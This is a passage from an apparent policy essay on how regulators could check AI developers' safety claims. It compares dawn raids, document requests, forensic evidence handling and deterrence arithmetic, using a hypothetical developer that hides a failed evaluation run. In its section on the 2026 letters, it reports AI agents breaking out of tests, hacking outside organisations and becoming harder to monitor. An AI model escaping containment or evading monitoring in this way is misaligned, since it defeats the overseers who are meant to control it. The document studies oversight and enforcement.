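Peter Ormosi tried to get around this in *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014) with a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many that were never caught. Ormosi treated repeat offenders as the marked fish and estimated that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms that take part in cartels. The method's weakness is that a company that has already paid a large fine may behave better or hide more carefully, but the result fits with the earlier ones.

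Nobody can make even this kind of estimate for AI safety claims, because there is no set of proven cases to start from. In some ways, a false claim would be harder to discover than a cartel. Customers may notice that every supplier has raised its prices in the same week, but Tolland's customers have no way of noticing that a biology test is missing from the model card. On the other hand, outsiders can test Tolland's model, and a surprising result could start an inquiry.

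### Documents that settled a case

In the 1980s, the Commission investigated the makers of PVC, the plastic used in pipes and window frames. The inspection that Hoechst refused in January 1987 was part of this investigation. At the British company ICI, officials found two planning documents from 1980, a checklist and a response to proposals. The documents described a new system of meetings between the producers, with agreed market shares and coordinated price rises.

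The producers argued that these papers showed only what somebody at ICI had been thinking. This was a serious objection, because a plan does not prove that anyone carried it out. But the Commission could also show that the producers had met and that their conduct closely matched the plan. In 1999 the General Court accepted that the documents were the basis of the cartel.

The same difficulty would arise at Tolland if officials found a message suggesting that the company leave the failed biology run out of the model card. Tolland would say it was one employee's bad idea. The message would be much stronger evidence if the evaluation log contained the failed run and the published card left it out.

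Handwritten notes also helped the Commission prove that the fruit companies Chiquita and Pacific Fruit had coordinated their banana prices in southern Europe. Representatives of the two companies met for lunch in Portugal on 28 July 2004, and a Pacific employee wrote down what they discussed. The Italian tax police later found the notes during a tax investigation and passed them to the Commission, which carried out its own inspections in November 2007. The Commission dated the start of the cartel to that lunch. In 2011 it fined Pacific's group €8.9 million, but it did not fine Chiquita because the company had applied for leniency.

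Pacific argued that the Commission should not have used papers from a tax investigation, but the Court of Justice rejected this in 2017. The case shows that finding evidence can depend heavily on luck. The officers who found the notes were not looking for a cartel, and the notes existed only because someone present had wanted a record.

The Commission told the OECD in 2018 that its officials still checked paper files at every inspection and still found "smoking guns" in notebooks and handwritten notes, although most of the relevant material was by then digital. It had also begun to encounter offices with no paper. An AI developer's office may well be one of these, but inspectors who went to Tolland only for the servers could miss a researcher's notebook containing the results of all five biology runs.

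### Inspections that ended without a case

Some inspections end with no infringement found. The Romanian Competition Council searched the local branch of the French bank Société Générale because it suspected several banks of secretly agreeing to raise interest rates on loans between banks. According to Hengeler Mueller's *Dawn raids and paper trails*, media reports had prompted the investigation. The council closed the case in 2013 without finding an infringement. The bank took its objections to the search as far as the European Court of Human Rights.

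The Commission's inspections have also failed to confirm its suspicions. In July 2013 it inspected Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica, which it suspected of abusing their position in the market for internet connections. It closed the investigation in October 2014, having found no evidence that the companies were trying to shut out competitors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what such a result means. The suspicion may have been wrong, the evidence may have been somewhere else, or the conduct may have been real but lawful. Plesner's *Uptick in fines for obstruction of dawn raids* points out that authorities may fine a company for obstructing an inspection even if they never find an infringement. If officials searched Tolland and then closed the case, Tolland might be tempted to tell customers that the authorities had confirmed its safety claims. The authority should say publicly what it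 looked for, so that nobody takes a search about biology scores as approval of everything else.

### Nvidia, 2023

Authorities have searched companies that develop AI or supply its chips, but for reasons other than checking safety claims. In September 2023 the French competition authority announced that it had made an unannounced visit to a company in the graphics card sector. It did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Nvidia, whose graphics processors most AI developers use to train their models.

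A judge had authorised the search under ordinary competition law. The authority said it suspected anticompetitive practices and that the visit followed from its wider study of cloud computing. It gave few details, but it was presumably looking for evidence about how Nvidia priced and allocated its chips. It also said that an inspection did not mean the company had broken the law.

The authority has not disclosed what its officials found in the search. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing to charge Nvidia, but by the middle of 2025 it had announced no charges or decision. Many of the AI models in use by then had been released after the search.

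According to A&O Shearman, the Commission carried out inspections in another part of the AI supply chain, the construction of data centres, in 2024.

### Meta, 2025

The Italian competition authority inspected Meta's Italian subsidiary on 29 July 2025, with help from a specialised unit of the Guardia di Finanza, the same police force that had found the banana notes. Meta had added its assistant, Meta AI, to the messaging service WhatsApp that March without asking users. The authority suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position by using WhatsApp's popularity to promote its assistant over rivals.

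Officials wanted evidence about that business strategy, not about whether Meta AI was safe or whether Meta had described it accurately. The authority has not published an account of what the officials copied.

In November 2025 the authority widened the case to include new terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which would have kept competing chatbots off the service. In December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while the main investigation continued. The order is good evidence that an authority with the power to impose interim measures can act within months. But Meta had given the terms to its business customers, so the authority did not need a search to learn about them, and the order is only weak evidence that the inspection made this possible.

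### X, 2026

The French search of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, comes closest to the subject of AI safety. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since early 2025, after members of parliament complained (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). X was originally suspected of manipulating the algorithm that decides which posts users see. In July 2025 X publicly refused to give the prosecutors access to that algorithm.

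The investigation then grew to include Grok, the chatbot built into X. On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, contacted the prosecutors about thousands of sexually explicit deepfakes that Grok had made of people without their consent. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, the prosecutors added the matter to the existing file. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

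French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists among the suspicions the promotion of far-right content, Holocaust denial by X's chatbot, and sexualised images of women and children. This was a criminal search under French law, so it did not depend on the AI Office's powers. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning in April. X denied wrongdoing.

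What the police took from the office does not appear to be public. The case was still open in late August, when Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. She made the call in a book about her work. In France, a judge takes that step when there is serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offence, but it is not a finding of guilt.

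The images Grok had produced were public on X, so the prosecutors did not need a search to find them. Internal records could help them with the harder question of what the company knew about the problem and whether it had decided to leave safeguards out. Those records would resemble the ones behind Tolland's claim (c). But a Paris office may hold few of them if the engineers and managers who made the decisions work in the United States.

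### The nearest thing to a search about a claim

None of these searches was about a safety claim, and there seems to be no public record of any authority searching an AI developer to check one. The closest precedent may be a British search of a company that sold data analysis to political campaigns.

Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of Facebook users and said it had deleted the data. It also boasted of having more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults. In March 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on television that she would ask for a warrant to search the company's London offices. The High Court granted the warrant four days later, and officers entered that evening. The announcement had given the company four days in which it could have destroyed evidence.

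Even so, the investigation collected about 700 terabytes of data, which let Denham's staff compare the company's public description of its data with what it held. In October 2020 Denham told Parliament that the boast about the 5,000 pieces of information may have been an exaggeration, and that the company's methods were mostly standard and used widely available technology. She reported this two and a half years after the search, and Cambridge Analytica had closed within weeks of being searched.

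## When an unannounced visit beats a document request

No authority appears to have searched an AI developer to check a safety claim, so the best evidence of how they check such claims comes from the letters they have sent. The EU and the United States both began sending them to leading developers in the second half of 2026.

### What the letters of 2026 asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal document requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

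In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that these companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

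Letters work well for questions like these. The company can tell the Commission something it doesn't know, which is how the company guards its models, and a developer can hardly hide that it never published a summary.

The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to an investigation. They concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but Constantin, relaying Euronews, writes that the Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Independent scientists on the panel contributed questions.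 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

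Asking about every breach was sensible, because it did not limit the answer to incidents the Commission already knew about. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another breakout, which outside researchers discovered before OpenAI or the AI Office. If someone had asked OpenAI for a full list the day before that discovery, an honest answer would have omitted the breakout. Inspectors might find traces of such an incident in logs that nobody had examined, but they would need to know roughly where to look.

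The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, so it can compare what each company told its customers with what its own staff wrote.

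The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. Those demands could be especially useful because an outside evaluator that tested a model may have kept its own copy of the results, which the developer cannot edit. For an AI regulator, that copy is about the closest equivalent to a second cartel member's files.

The companies knew the FTC's demands were coming. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed the investigation and that demands would follow in the coming weeks. The warning probably did little harm to the investigation, since both companies had disclosed their incidents in July and could expect questions. It would have done more harm if the investigation had concerned something the companies thought nobody else knew.

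### Slow answers and wrong answers

Companies typically take 40 to 90 days to answer a document request in EU competition cases, according to Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, three lawyers at Linklaters. A company may legitimately need all of that time to find the right files, check them for legal privilege and mark business secrets, but a dishonest one can also use it to work out which records contradict its story.

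Law firms' advice to honest clients shows how much a company can prepare for a document request. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) tells developers to confirm that their documentation is "complete, up to date, and internally consistent" and to set up procedures for answering requests. This is good advice, but inconsistencies often lead investigators to false claims, so an authority that wants to find inconsistencies should inspect before the company has corrected them.

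The main safeguard against a false answer is the penalty for giving one, which under the AI Act can be as high as the fine for breaking the underlying rules. If a developer does not answer, the European Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer, as Euractiv explains. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) also lets it reopen a closed case that relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

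In the United States, when the FTC demands information from a company, someone there must swear that the company has handed over everything demanded. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, but if a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court.

These penalties work only if somebody discovers that the answer was wrong. In 2014, when Facebook was buying WhatsApp, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might begin linking users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. The Commission could catch the error because Facebook later used the technology in public. If Tolland told the Commission that it had run its biology test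 only once, it would have no reason to announce the other four runs.

### Meta and the search terms

An authority can choose the search terms itself to try to stop a company from picking which documents to hand over. The Commission did this in May 2020, while investigating how Facebook, now Meta, used data. It ordered the company to hand over every internal document that matched a long list of terms, and threatened penalties of up to €8 million a day if it did not.

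Facebook went to court, saying that it had already supplied about 315,000 documents (1.7 million pages) and that search phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us" would catch large amounts of irrelevant material. Some of that material was private, including employees' medical information and messages about their families.

In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the order until the Commission arranged better protection for sensitive personal documents. The Commission then agreed to view those documents in a virtual data room, where a few of its officials would decide, with Meta's lawyers present, which ones were relevant. In May 2023 the General Court upheld the request with that safeguard. It accepted that a search can be necessary for an investigation even if many of the results are irrelevant, and Meta appealed the judgment.

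A broad request can therefore be more intrusive than a visit. Inspectors usually decide whether a document is relevant before adding it to the file, and the company's lawyers can object on the spot. Under the original order, Facebook would have had to send everything that matched, and officials would have read it later in Brussels. The dispute also delayed the work, and three years passed between the request and the judgment.

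A search for "biology" and "threshold" might also miss the Tolland researchers' messages if they called the failed biology test "run 4" or "the bad one". And the search terms would reveal fairly precisely to Tolland's lawyers what the Commission suspected, and they could use them to quickly find the messages that mattered before anyone else read them.

### What happens when inspectors give no warning

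Researchers have compared announced and unannounced checks in other fields, with results that at first seem to conflict.

The most rigorous comparison of unannounced and announced inspections found that surprise made no difference. Lars Ehlers and colleagues invited every public hospital in Denmark to join the trial, reported in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017). Of the 23 that agreed, they randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Nine trained surveyors, also randomly assigned to teams, checked the hospitals against 113 indicators covering management, patient care and safety.

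The trial produced 16,202 usable measurements. The surveyors found problems 0.6 percentage points less often in the unannounced group, a difference well within what chance could produce. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points fewer problems to 1.3 points more, so a large benefit from surprise is unlikely, at least for hospitals like these. Surprise did not help with the most important safety standards either.

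The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspected American drug factories without warning but often gave foreign ones weeks of notice. In January 2014 it began a pilot in India in which inspectors arrived with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections leading to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015.

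In January 2014, at the start of the pilot, inspectors arrived a day early at the drug company Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa. According to Eban, they found workers backdating documents for the visit. An inspector who arrived on the agreed day could have seen much tidier records. The FDA barred the factory from supplying drugs to the American market after announcing that staff had retested materials that failed quality tests until they got acceptable results, and had neither reported nor investigated the failures. Tolland might have done something very similar with its five biology runs.

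The 60% figure is weaker evidence than the Danish trial because the FDA did not randomly assign factories to the two kinds of visit. It also put experienced investigators on the pilot when it was already worried about Indian manufacturers, so better inspectors or more suspicion may explain some of the increase. Neither explains the backdating at Toansa, which the workers were doing because they expected a visit.

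*Unwatched Pollution* (Eric Zou, 2021) examines a case where inspection times were predictable. Many American air quality monitors measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule that the federal government publishes in advance. Zou used daily satellite images to compare days when the monitors were on with days when they were off. The air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The gap was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was more likely to fail the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped arrange the improvement.

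The average gap of 1.6% is small, but it appeared across a whole country without anyone forging a document, because people knew when the monitors would be running.

The studies most plausibly differ because some of the things inspectors checked could be changed faster than others. A factory can postpone some work for a day, and a clerk can backdate a form in minutes, but a hospital cannot retrain its nurses or redesign how it hands over patients in the few weeks before a visit. The stakes may also matter. An Indian factory could lose its American customers after a bad inspection, while the Danish hospitals had volunteered for a trial and probably had less to hide. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the two explanations, but both suggest that advance notice would help an AI developer hide a false claim.

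Tolland's records would fall at both ends of this range. Someone could delete a chat about the failed run in seconds, or write committee minutes in an afternoon. Removing the run from the evaluation log and every backup might take longer. But if Tolland never filtered its training data, it could not fix that before officials arrived. It would have to train the model again, which could take months and a great deal of money, and customers would still be using the old one. An unannounced visit would help preserve the data manifest, which Tolland could edit, but officials could still test the model even if they gave notice.

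### How often inspectors would have to come

The prospect of a visit can also influence companies that officials never get round to visiting, if it makes a false claim a bad bet. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning for crime in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will not make a false claim if:

**inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from the false claim**

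The inspection probability is the chance that officials visit a company that has made a false claim. The detection probability is the chance that, if they visit, they prove the claim is false.

Suppose that hiding the failed biology run would bring Tolland €100 million in extra sales and that the penalty for hiding it is €600 million. If inspectors prove half of the false claims they investigate, a visit costs a guilty company €300 million on average. Officials then have to visit more than one in three guilty companies to make hiding such a result unprofitable, because €100 million is a third of €300 million.

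Now suppose Tolland gets notice and uses it to clean up, which cuts the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.2. A visit then costs a guilty company only €120 million on average, so the inspection probability has to exceed 83%.

This is a large difference for an authority that cannot tell in advance which companies are lying. Among 30 developers, roughly the number that received requests in August, it would have to make more than ten surprise visits or more than 25 announced ones before the evidence disappeared. Even ten would be ambitious. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 staff work on AI safety, and they have many other duties. The national competition authorities that carried out dawn raids in 2024 averaged about three each.

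Tips from employees would make the target easier to reach, because they raise a guilty company's chance of a visit without increasing the total number of visits.

The size of the company also limits the penalty. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, only a company with a turnover of at least €20 billion can be fined €600 million. If Tolland's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined at most €60 million. The false claim would then be profitable even if officials were certain to visit and prove it false. To deter such claims, lawmakers would need to raise the maximum fine or create a power to take away the profit.

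Under the same formula, letters remain attractive because an authority can write to every developer at once, which makes the probability of a check 100%. A letter sent to everyone would deter Tolland from lying if it exposed just over one false claim in six, because one sixth of €600 million is €100 million. Surprise visits that expose half of the false claims they check, but reach only one guilty company in five, would expose one in ten overall. An authority that is good at writing questions might therefore achieve more with letters than with a few visits. But the company chooses which documents to send, so it seems doubtful that a letter would expose one false claim in six when the company has deliberately hidden a test run.

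Becker's formula omits several factors. It treats the company as a single person who pays the fine and keeps the profit. In practice, the manager who left out the bad run may have collected a bonus and moved to another company long before the decision, especially if the case takes more than four years, as the average cartel case does. A distant fine also weighs less than immediate revenue. On the other hand, a public finding that Tolland lied could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, which might hurt the company more than the fine.

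The formula also implies that doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the number of visits. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that people respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. If managers respond the same way, the number of visits matters more than the formula suggests. But companies may also respond to more visits by writing less down, which would lower the detection probability.

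Some false claims are mistakes, and a company cannot weigh the consequences of a mistake it does not know about. The threat of a visit may make staff check their figures more carefully, but the formula cannot be used to predict how much. It also leaves out the burden on honest companies, which have to stop work and pay lawyers while officials go through their files.

### When to write and when to visit

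The choice between a document request and a visit depends mainly on whether the company could destroy or change the evidence before it had to answer. It also depends on whether officials know enough to ask for the right document, and whether somebody outside the company has a copy. The table applies these criteria to several suspicions about Tolland, assuming the authority has the legal power to do either.

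| Suspicion | First step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model card does not say which checkpoint took the biology test | Letter to Tolland | Tolland can easily answer, and the omission may be an oversight |
| The biology test was too easy | Evaluation of the model | Experts can design a harder test, and Tolland's files cannot settle the question |
| An outside tester got a worse score than Tolland published | Letter to the tester | The tester has its own records, and the two may have used different settings |
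| Tolland never filtered its training data | Visit if there are signs of forgery, otherwise a letter and tests of the model | Staff could change the manifest quickly but could not retrain the model in time |
| Tolland left a failed run out of the model card | Visit | Staff could delete the run and the messages about it |
| The safety committee wrote its approval after the launch | Visit | Drafts and messages that show the true date could disappear |

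A visit is the right first step for the last two only if officials have the grounds for suspicion that courts require, and a rumour would not be enough. If an employee reported the failed run and supplied a copy of the log, officials would have better grounds for a visit but might need it less, since Tolland could no longer destroy the only copy. They might still want to visit to find out who decided to omit the run.

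A document request sent too early reveals what the authority is looking for. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must state the purpose of a request and specify the information it wants. Suppose the AI Office asked Tolland for "all biology tests run on checkpoints from March". Tolland would learn the subject and the month, and if only four people knew about the March run, it could probably guess who had talked. Those four people could also agree on an explanation before anyone questioned them separately.

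The loss can be large enough to undo the deterrent effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authority writes to every developer, and the letters expose 10% of false claims. It also visits one guilty company in five. If the visits still come as a surprise, and each has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim that the letter missed, letters and visits together expose 19% of false claims. With a penalty of €600 million, the average penalty per false claim is €114 million, which is more than the gain of €100 million. If the letters alert the companies and the chance of exposure per visit falls to 20%, the total falls to 13.6% and the average penalty to about €82 million. Lying is then profitable again, even though the authority has done the same amount of work.

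An authority that already has a copy of the failed run from an employee can still reasonably write to Tolland before inspecting, because a letter forces the company to commit to an answer. If Tolland replied that it had run the test once and inspectors later found five runs, it could no longer say that the model card was just a summary, and the false reply would be a separate offence. But if the authority still has to find the failed run in Tolland's files, writing first would risk losing the evidence it needs to prove a reply false.

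For now the Commission cannot visit Tolland over its model, but it can write letters that reveal less about what it suspects. If it sent every developer the same questions, as it did when it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, no company could tell whether it was under suspicion. It could ask for a complete list of test runs on all checkpoints, without mentioning biology or March, and set a deadline of a few days, since Tolland's systems may be able to produce the list automatically. It could write to outside testers first, although one of them might warn Tolland.

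## Securing and copying digital evidence on site

Once officials arrive unannounced and hand over the inspection decision, anyone in the building with a phone can start deleting messages, so officials need to secure the records before they read them. The European Commission's explanatory note, revised in March 2024, describes how its inspectors do this in competition cases. The AI Office has similar powers under Article 75a, so an inspection of an AI developer would probably follow much the same steps.

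### The first hours

The International Competition Network's *Management of Electronically Stored Information (ESI) in searches, raids and inspections* (2022) advises officials to find out before the visit which cloud services the company uses, where its servers are, who runs its IT and how much data to expect. It recommends doing this research through an anonymous internet connection, because the company might notice a competition authority browsing its website.

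On arrival, the inspectors prove their identity and hand over a certified copy of the inspection decision. The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors can enter and occupy offices without waiting for them, and will accept only a short delay before examining records. From this point the company must preserve evidence and tell its staff to do the same.

The inspectors can then require the company to block individual accounts, disconnect computers from the network and switch on litigation holds. A litigation hold, available in many email and chat systems, keeps messages even if a user deletes them. Blocking a Tolland researcher's account stops the researcher from deleting anything, and a hold also protects the messages from deletion by colleagues or automatic clean-up.

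Officials should leave running computers switched on, because working memory may contain passwords and encryption keys that are lost when the power goes off. Unplugging the network cable can also destroy evidence by closing connections that might have led officials to other stores of data. The International Competition Network suggests recording those connections first.

To search everyone's files, the inspectors need administrator access, so they usually work with the company's own system administrator. The network recommends supervising this person throughout, since someone who can open every mailbox can probably also delete emails. The Commission's inspectors can ask for log files that show how the company carried out their instructions.

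### Copying, searching and wiping

Inspectors make forensic copies with a write blocker, a device or program that lets them read a disk without changing it. A full copy includes the parts of the disk that the computer treats as empty, where deleted files often remain until new data overwrites them. The Commission told the OECD that it has been able to restore such files since 2006, when it set up a forensic IT team.

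Inspectors check the copy by comparing its hash with the original's. SHA-256, a common method of computing hashes, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one score in a log of a million lines would alter the hash as much. But inspectors cannot tell from a hash whether somebody changed the log before the hash was recorded.

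Officials also need a record of who handled the evidence and when. The International Competition Network advises them to photograph the premises, note serial numbers and write down the time on each computer's clock. The time could matter for claim (c), because a clock that is two hours slow could make a late approval by Tolland's safety committee look as if it came before the launch.

The inspectors then choose which employees, periods and types of file to start with, load the data onto their own system and search it mainly by keyword. They add keywords as they learn more from documents, staff and colleagues who are inspecting other companies at the same time. Company representatives may watch the search, but the Commission does not give them the keywords. Some national authorities discuss keywords with the company and then treat every matching document as relevant.

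The company can review the documents the inspectors have selected. It may object that a document falls outside the inspection's subject matter or that legal professional privilege protects it. When the selection is final, the company signs a list of the documents and receives a copy of them, and the inspectors take away two identical encrypted copies. The inspectors then wipe their equipment so that no known technique could reconstruct the rest of the data.

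Wiping protects the company's unrelated business and its employees' privacy, but inspectors then cannot search the data again when they learn something new. If an engineer explained a month later that "the bad one" meant the failed biology run, the inspectors could search only the documents they had kept. One authority told the International Competition Network that it had destroyed a forensic copy before its case closed and then could not refute some of the companies' challenges in court.

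### Finishing the search in Brussels

A continued inspection gives officials more time before they have to wipe anything. In Brussels, the inspectors invite the company to watch them open the sealed envelope that holds the copy. The search then continues under the same rules, and company representatives may attend. The Commission can also leave the sealed envelope with the company and return for it on a later, announced visit.

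The courts tested this practice in a case about high-voltage power cables. The Commission inspected Nexans in France and Prysmian in Italy on 28 January 2009. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, the inspectors at Nexans discovered on the third day that somebody had deleted the contents of an employee's hard drive after the inspection began. They recovered some of the files, copied the drive and took the copies to Brussels in envelopes, which they opened there a month later. Stibbe's *Home, but not alone* (2020) reports that the review in Brussels lasted eight working days, twice as long as the visit.

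Nexans argued that the Commission should have examined the data before copying it and done all the work at the company's offices. It said that copying so much unread material put its privileged documents at risk. This worry was reasonable, since a forensic copy of a whole drive includes any privileged documents on it, and removing them first would make the copy incomplete.

The Court of Justice rejected Nexans' appeal in July 2020 and a similar one from Prysmian that September. As *European Commission's Investigative Powers In Dawn Raids Clarified* (Vanhanen, 2020) explains, the Court reasoned that the strict legal limits on the Commission's powers of inspection do not require courts to read those powers narrowly. An inspection must begin at the company's premises but need not end there, and a long stay can disrupt a business more than a review in Brussels. The company keeps the same rights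 in both places.

The Commission still needs a good reason to move the search, such as making it more effective or sparing the company disruption, and it must repay any extra costs of the move. It must also finish within a reasonable time. Nexans and Prysmian did not argue that a month's gap was too long, so the courts did not have to set a limit.

Continued inspections have become normal in Europe. The European Competition Network's *ECN recommendation on the power to collect digital evidence* says that authorities use them in most of their inspections. But whether an authority can use them depends on how the law describes its power to inspect. The OECD reports that the Swedish competition authority copied data from two subsidiaries of the lock maker Assa Abloy and, while reading it, found signs of a different infringement. In 2015 a Swedish court refused to let the authority search the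 data again for evidence of that infringement, partly because Swedish law referred to inspections "at companies' premises".

Article 75a resembles the EU competition rules more closely than it resembles the Swedish law, so the Nexans reasoning should help the AI Office. The Office would probably need the extra time, because few inspectors could understand a developer's training records within a week.

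### Three companies that obstructed inspections

The energy company E.ON received the largest of the three fines described here. In May 2006, Commission inspectors locked documents in a room at its Munich offices overnight and put a plastic seal across the door. The next morning, the seal had moved slightly and showed the word "VOID", which was designed to appear if anyone peeled it off. E.ON suggested that vibrations, humidity or a cleaning product might have caused this. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million in 2008 and did not have to prove that anyone had opened the door. The EU courts upheld the fine.

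A seal on a door is less useful when people can reach the same files from another building. When Steppe and colleagues asked competition lawyers about this, 31% of the 168 who answered said physical seals had become obsolete. Nearly half saw potential in digital seals, which could lock files in the cloud, although some warned that locking too much could stop a company from operating. At Tolland, officials could try making the folder of test logs read-only while leaving the chatbot running.

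The case of EPH, a Czech energy group, shows why inspectors have to check that an account stays blocked. When the Commission inspected EPH's Prague offices in November 2009, it told the company to block several email accounts. On the second day, the inspectors discovered that someone had changed the password to one account, which let its owner back in. On the third day, they found that an employee had asked the IT department to divert incoming emails from some of the blocked accounts. The Commission fined EPH and a subsidiary €2.5 million in 2012.

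International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of perfume ingredients, was the first company the European Commission fined for deleting messages from a phone app. The Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024) describes an inspection of IFF's French subsidiary in March 2023. A senior employee learned that he was a target and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. He then handed over the phone, and the company did not disclose the deletion. The inspectors noticed the deletion when they examined the phone, and recovered most or possibly all of the relevant messages.

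The Commission considered a fine of 0.3% of turnover appropriate, but halved it because IFF admitted the deletion at once, helped to restore the messages and accepted liability. The company paid €15.9 million, or 0.15% of its 2023 turnover of about €10.6 billion. The maximum fine was about €106 million.

Clifford Chance's *€15.9 million for deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024) notes that national authorities had punished similar conduct before. In 2019, for example, the Dutch authority fined a company €1.84 million after employees left WhatsApp groups and deleted chats during an inspection.

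In all these cases, people made mistakes that inspectors could see. The International Competition Network accepts that someone could delete a single message thread without leaving a trace. That person would not appear in any list of fines, so the cases cannot show how often deletion succeeds.

### When deletion pays

A company that deletes evidence risks a fine for obstruction, but it may avoid a larger one for the conduct it is hiding. In EU competition cases, the maximum fine for a cartel is 10% of turnover, ten times the maximum for obstruction.

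Suppose Tolland has a turnover of €2 billion and a log that would cost it €60 million, the 3% maximum that the AI Act sets for model developers. Suppose also that officials will certainly find the log unless somebody deletes it, and that obstruction carries the same 1% maximum as in competition cases, which for Tolland is €20 million. If Tolland deletes the log and officials recover it, Tolland pays both fines. If they don't, it pays nothing. A company that cares only about money will therefore delete the log if:

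**chance of recovery × (€60 million + obstruction fine) < €60 million**

With the maximum obstruction fine, a developer can expect to save money by deleting the log unless officials have at least a 75% chance of recovering it. At the rate IFF paid, 0.15% of turnover (here €3 million), that chance would have to be about 95%. Good forensic work can therefore do more to discourage deletion than the fines the Commission has imposed so far.

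This calculation exaggerates the temptation in some ways. Officials might never have found the log even if the company had kept it, and the Commission can increase the fine for a cartel if the company obstructed the investigation. A company caught deleting evidence also loses much of its credibility. But the EU fines the company for obstruction, not the person who deletes the message. In the United States, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, which probably deters employees more than a fine of 0.15% of their employer's turnover.

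### Disappearing messages and personal phones

Many messaging apps can delete messages automatically after a day or a week. If Tolland's safety committee used such a timer, its messages from the week before launch would probably be gone long before officials arrived, without anyone having broken the inspection rules. Officials could still look for screenshots, copies on other members' phones and the date someone turned on the timer. If that was the day the biology score came in, the committee would need to explain the timing.

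The Commission's explanatory note says that deleting business records may be obstruction even if it happens through negligence. A company that learns of an inspection and leaves its deletion timers running during the visit might therefore be liable, although the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for this. Officials should ask staff to turn the timers off in the first few minutes, before they start on the servers, where most data will last longer.

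American courts can also let a jury hold missing records against a company. While Google was fighting a lawsuit by the games company Epic, it let employees use chats that disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. A similar rule for safety claims would reduce the benefit of deletion, since a missing log could count against the developer almost as heavily as a damaging one. The rule would have to cover only records that the company had a duty to keep, or it would punish developers for routine deletion. American authorities have also issued guidance on preserving disappearing messages. Linklaters' *Hold the phone* cites this guidance and the IFF case as signs that authorities are paying closer attention to such messages.

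Staff may also discuss work on their own phones. The Commission says its inspectors can examine private devices found on the premises if employees use them for work. They may also look briefly at a phone that its owner describes as purely private, to check that it contains no business records.

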